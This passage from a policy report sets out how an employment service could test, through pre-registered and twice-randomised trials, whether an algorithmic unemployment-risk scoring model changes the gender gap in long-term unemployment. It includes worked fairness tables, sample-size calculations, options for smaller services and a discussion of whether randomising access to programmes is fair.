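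The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports that a package agreed in May 2026 postponed them. Recruitment systems such as Barcelona's are on the high-risk list. A tool that decides who gets a public training place may fall under a separate entry, on access to essential public benefits and services. The Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for monitoring its performance, although much of the necessary data belongs to the organisation using the system. An employment service that builds its own model would be both provider and user. It could do all this monitoring and still not know whether the gap in long-term unemployment had changed, because the Act does not require a comparison with similar people for whom nobody used the model.

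### Designing the check

Before anyone sees results, the service should publish its definition of long-term unemployment, how it will treat people who leave the register for unknown reasons, which groups it will compare and how large a change in the gap between groups would matter. Otherwise it could try several definitions and groups and report the most favourable result. The choice of groups mattered in Barcelona, where the overall comparison did not show the gaps in full-time and better-paid jobs.

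For each person, the employment service should store the score, its date, the model version, whether the caseworker opened the score, what she decided and, if she departed from the recommendation, why. It should also record which programmes had places left and which one the person attended. The service should agree with the data protection authority in advance how long to keep these records, so that a later dispute over retention does not force it to delete them.

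Caseworkers may still ignore the scores. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying them bonuses during a trial for following the recommendations. This would make an effect easier to detect, but the trial would test a different system from one in which caseworkers decide freely. The bonuses could also weaken the legal defence that succeeded in Austria, which relied on advisers using their own judgement.

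A sound check would randomise twice. In the first draw, the service calculates scores for everyone but hides them from caseworkers for a random half of people, as in the 21 offices. Comparing the gap in long-term unemployment between the two halves shows what using the scores changed.

The service can estimate flagged people's risk of long-term unemployment without a programme by using a second random draw to allocate programme places among them. It then knows each person's chance of getting a place, so it no longer has to assume that the files contain everything caseworkers considered. The first draw, which splits people into two halves, cannot reveal this risk because caseworkers send people on programmes in both halves.

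In the earlier example of a programme that helps women more than men, the model flagged 400 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men. Suppose a lottery now gives half of the flagged people in each group a place, and nobody else attends a programme. A year later, the service finds:

| Long-term unemployed | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, no place (200 people) | 120 | 120 |
| Flagged, with a place (200 people) | 90 | 108 |
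| Not flagged (600 people) | 150 | 150 |

The 200 flagged women without a place represent all 400, so 240 flagged women would have become long-term unemployed without the programme. The same is true of the men. The service can now report both kinds of criteria next to the actual rates:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, recorded outcomes | 58.3% | 60.3% |
| True positive rate, without the programme | 61.5% | 61.5% |
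| Flags that are correct, recorded outcomes | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Flags that are correct, without the programme | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Actual long-term unemployment | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| Long-term unemployment without the programme | 39.0% | 39.0% |

As before, the recorded criteria make the model look worse for women, although it identified need equally well in both groups.

The service should wait for every outcome before analysing the trial. If people join throughout 2027, the twelve-month results will be complete at the end of 2028. Stopping earlier would leave some unemployment spells unfinished, as happened when researchers built the Fribourg tool. The service should also keep the same model and rule throughout the trial, or analyse each version separately.

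### How many people a trial needs

The first draw creates four cells: women and men whose scores caseworkers can use, and women and men whose scores are hidden. If each cell has $n$ people and a long-term unemployment rate near $p$, random variation contributes a variance of $p(1-p)/n$ to each cell's rate. The change in the gap combines all four rates, so the variances add up. To detect a change of $\delta$, the service needs

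$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 4p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size. With $p = 0.40$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $n$ is about 75,000.

| Change in the gap | People in each cell | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 75,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 points | 19,000 | 75,000 |
| 3 points | 8,400 | 33,000 |
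| 5 points | 3,000 | 12,000 |

A realistic aim for a trial is to detect a change of about one percentage point in the gender gap, because the fairness constraints in the Swiss simulation changed it by at most 0.9 points with the 2003 places. Detecting a change that small would take about 370,000 people. A trial with 5,500 people, as in Fribourg, could detect only a change of about 7 points or more, even if half were women and the rate of long-term unemployment was 40 per cent.

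Several practical problems raise the number further:

- **Small groups.** If one of the two groups makes up only 20 per cent of jobseekers, the total for a one-point change rises from 300,000 to about 470,000.
- **Unused scores.** If caseworkers look at only 37 per cent of the scores, a one-point change among the people affected becomes 0.37 points in the whole sample. The trial then needs about 2.2 million people.
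- **Randomising caseworkers.** One caseworker's clients may have similar outcomes because of how she works, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. This matters less for a gap than for an overall rate, because most caseworkers see people from both groups and whatever affects both equally cancels out.

A trial needs fewer jobseekers when the base rate is lower. At 15 per cent, close to the German figure, detecting a one-point change takes about 160,000 in total. A German trial could recruit that many quickly, since the 2 per cent sample for 2016 implies roughly 4.5 million new spells a year. Recruitment would be harder in Switzerland. With the 20 per cent base rate in Räz's data, a trial covering every jobseeker for a year could detect a change of about 1.1 points between two groups of equal size.

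### What smaller services can do

A small service can join others in a shared trial if they all agree on the outcome, the groups and the rule for using scores. It can also recruit for several years, though the labour market may change during that time.

A check could also start with decisions, which are easier to measure than their effects on unemployment. Suppose a quarter of jobseekers attend a programme, and the service wants to know whether using scores changes the gap between women's and men's attendance rates by 5 percentage points. By the same formula, the check would need about 9,400 people in total, and it would produce results within months. These would show whether the model moves places from one group to another, but not whether the places help.

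Another option is to randomise only near the cutoff, where the score determines who gets a place. The model often changes nothing for people far from the cutoff, so including them dilutes the result. However, an estimate that excludes them applies only to people near the cutoff, who may benefit more or less than others.

If the sample is still small, the service should publish the range of changes it cannot rule out. In a trial of 5,500 people with a base rate of 40 per cent, an estimated change of zero would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 points either way. This result would make a 10-point widening of the gap implausible, but the service should not report it as "no effect on fairness".

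### Is it fair to randomise help?

When there are fewer places than suitable people, the service must refuse somebody under any rule. The main objection to a lottery is that it can refuse someone who needs help, but a lottery that fills every place helps just as many people. The service can weight the lottery towards people at higher risk and exempt urgent cases, as long as it records each person's chance of a place and uses it in the analysis.

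Uncertainty about the programmes also makes a lottery easier to justify. Job-search training seems to have raised the risk of long-term unemployment in Switzerland in 2003, so people who missed a place may have been better off. Hiding a score is an even smaller intervention, particularly when the forecasts are as unreliable as those in Fribourg.

Compulsory programmes are harder to justify on these grounds. Swiss jobseekers who refuse an assigned programme can lose benefits for a time, so a lottery might impose a burden on people who never agreed to take part. A service could let participants decline without a penalty and measure the effect of *offering* a place. It should also tell jobseekers about the trial and have an independent committee review the plan.

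Employment services have randomised help before. Behncke and colleagues report a Kentucky study, based on random assignment, which found that the state's profiling system shortened benefit receipt by 2.2 weeks. Michigan compared targeted referrals of welfare recipients with random ones, and targeting improved employment at a reasonable cost. Michigan needed the random group to know whether its targeting was better than chance.
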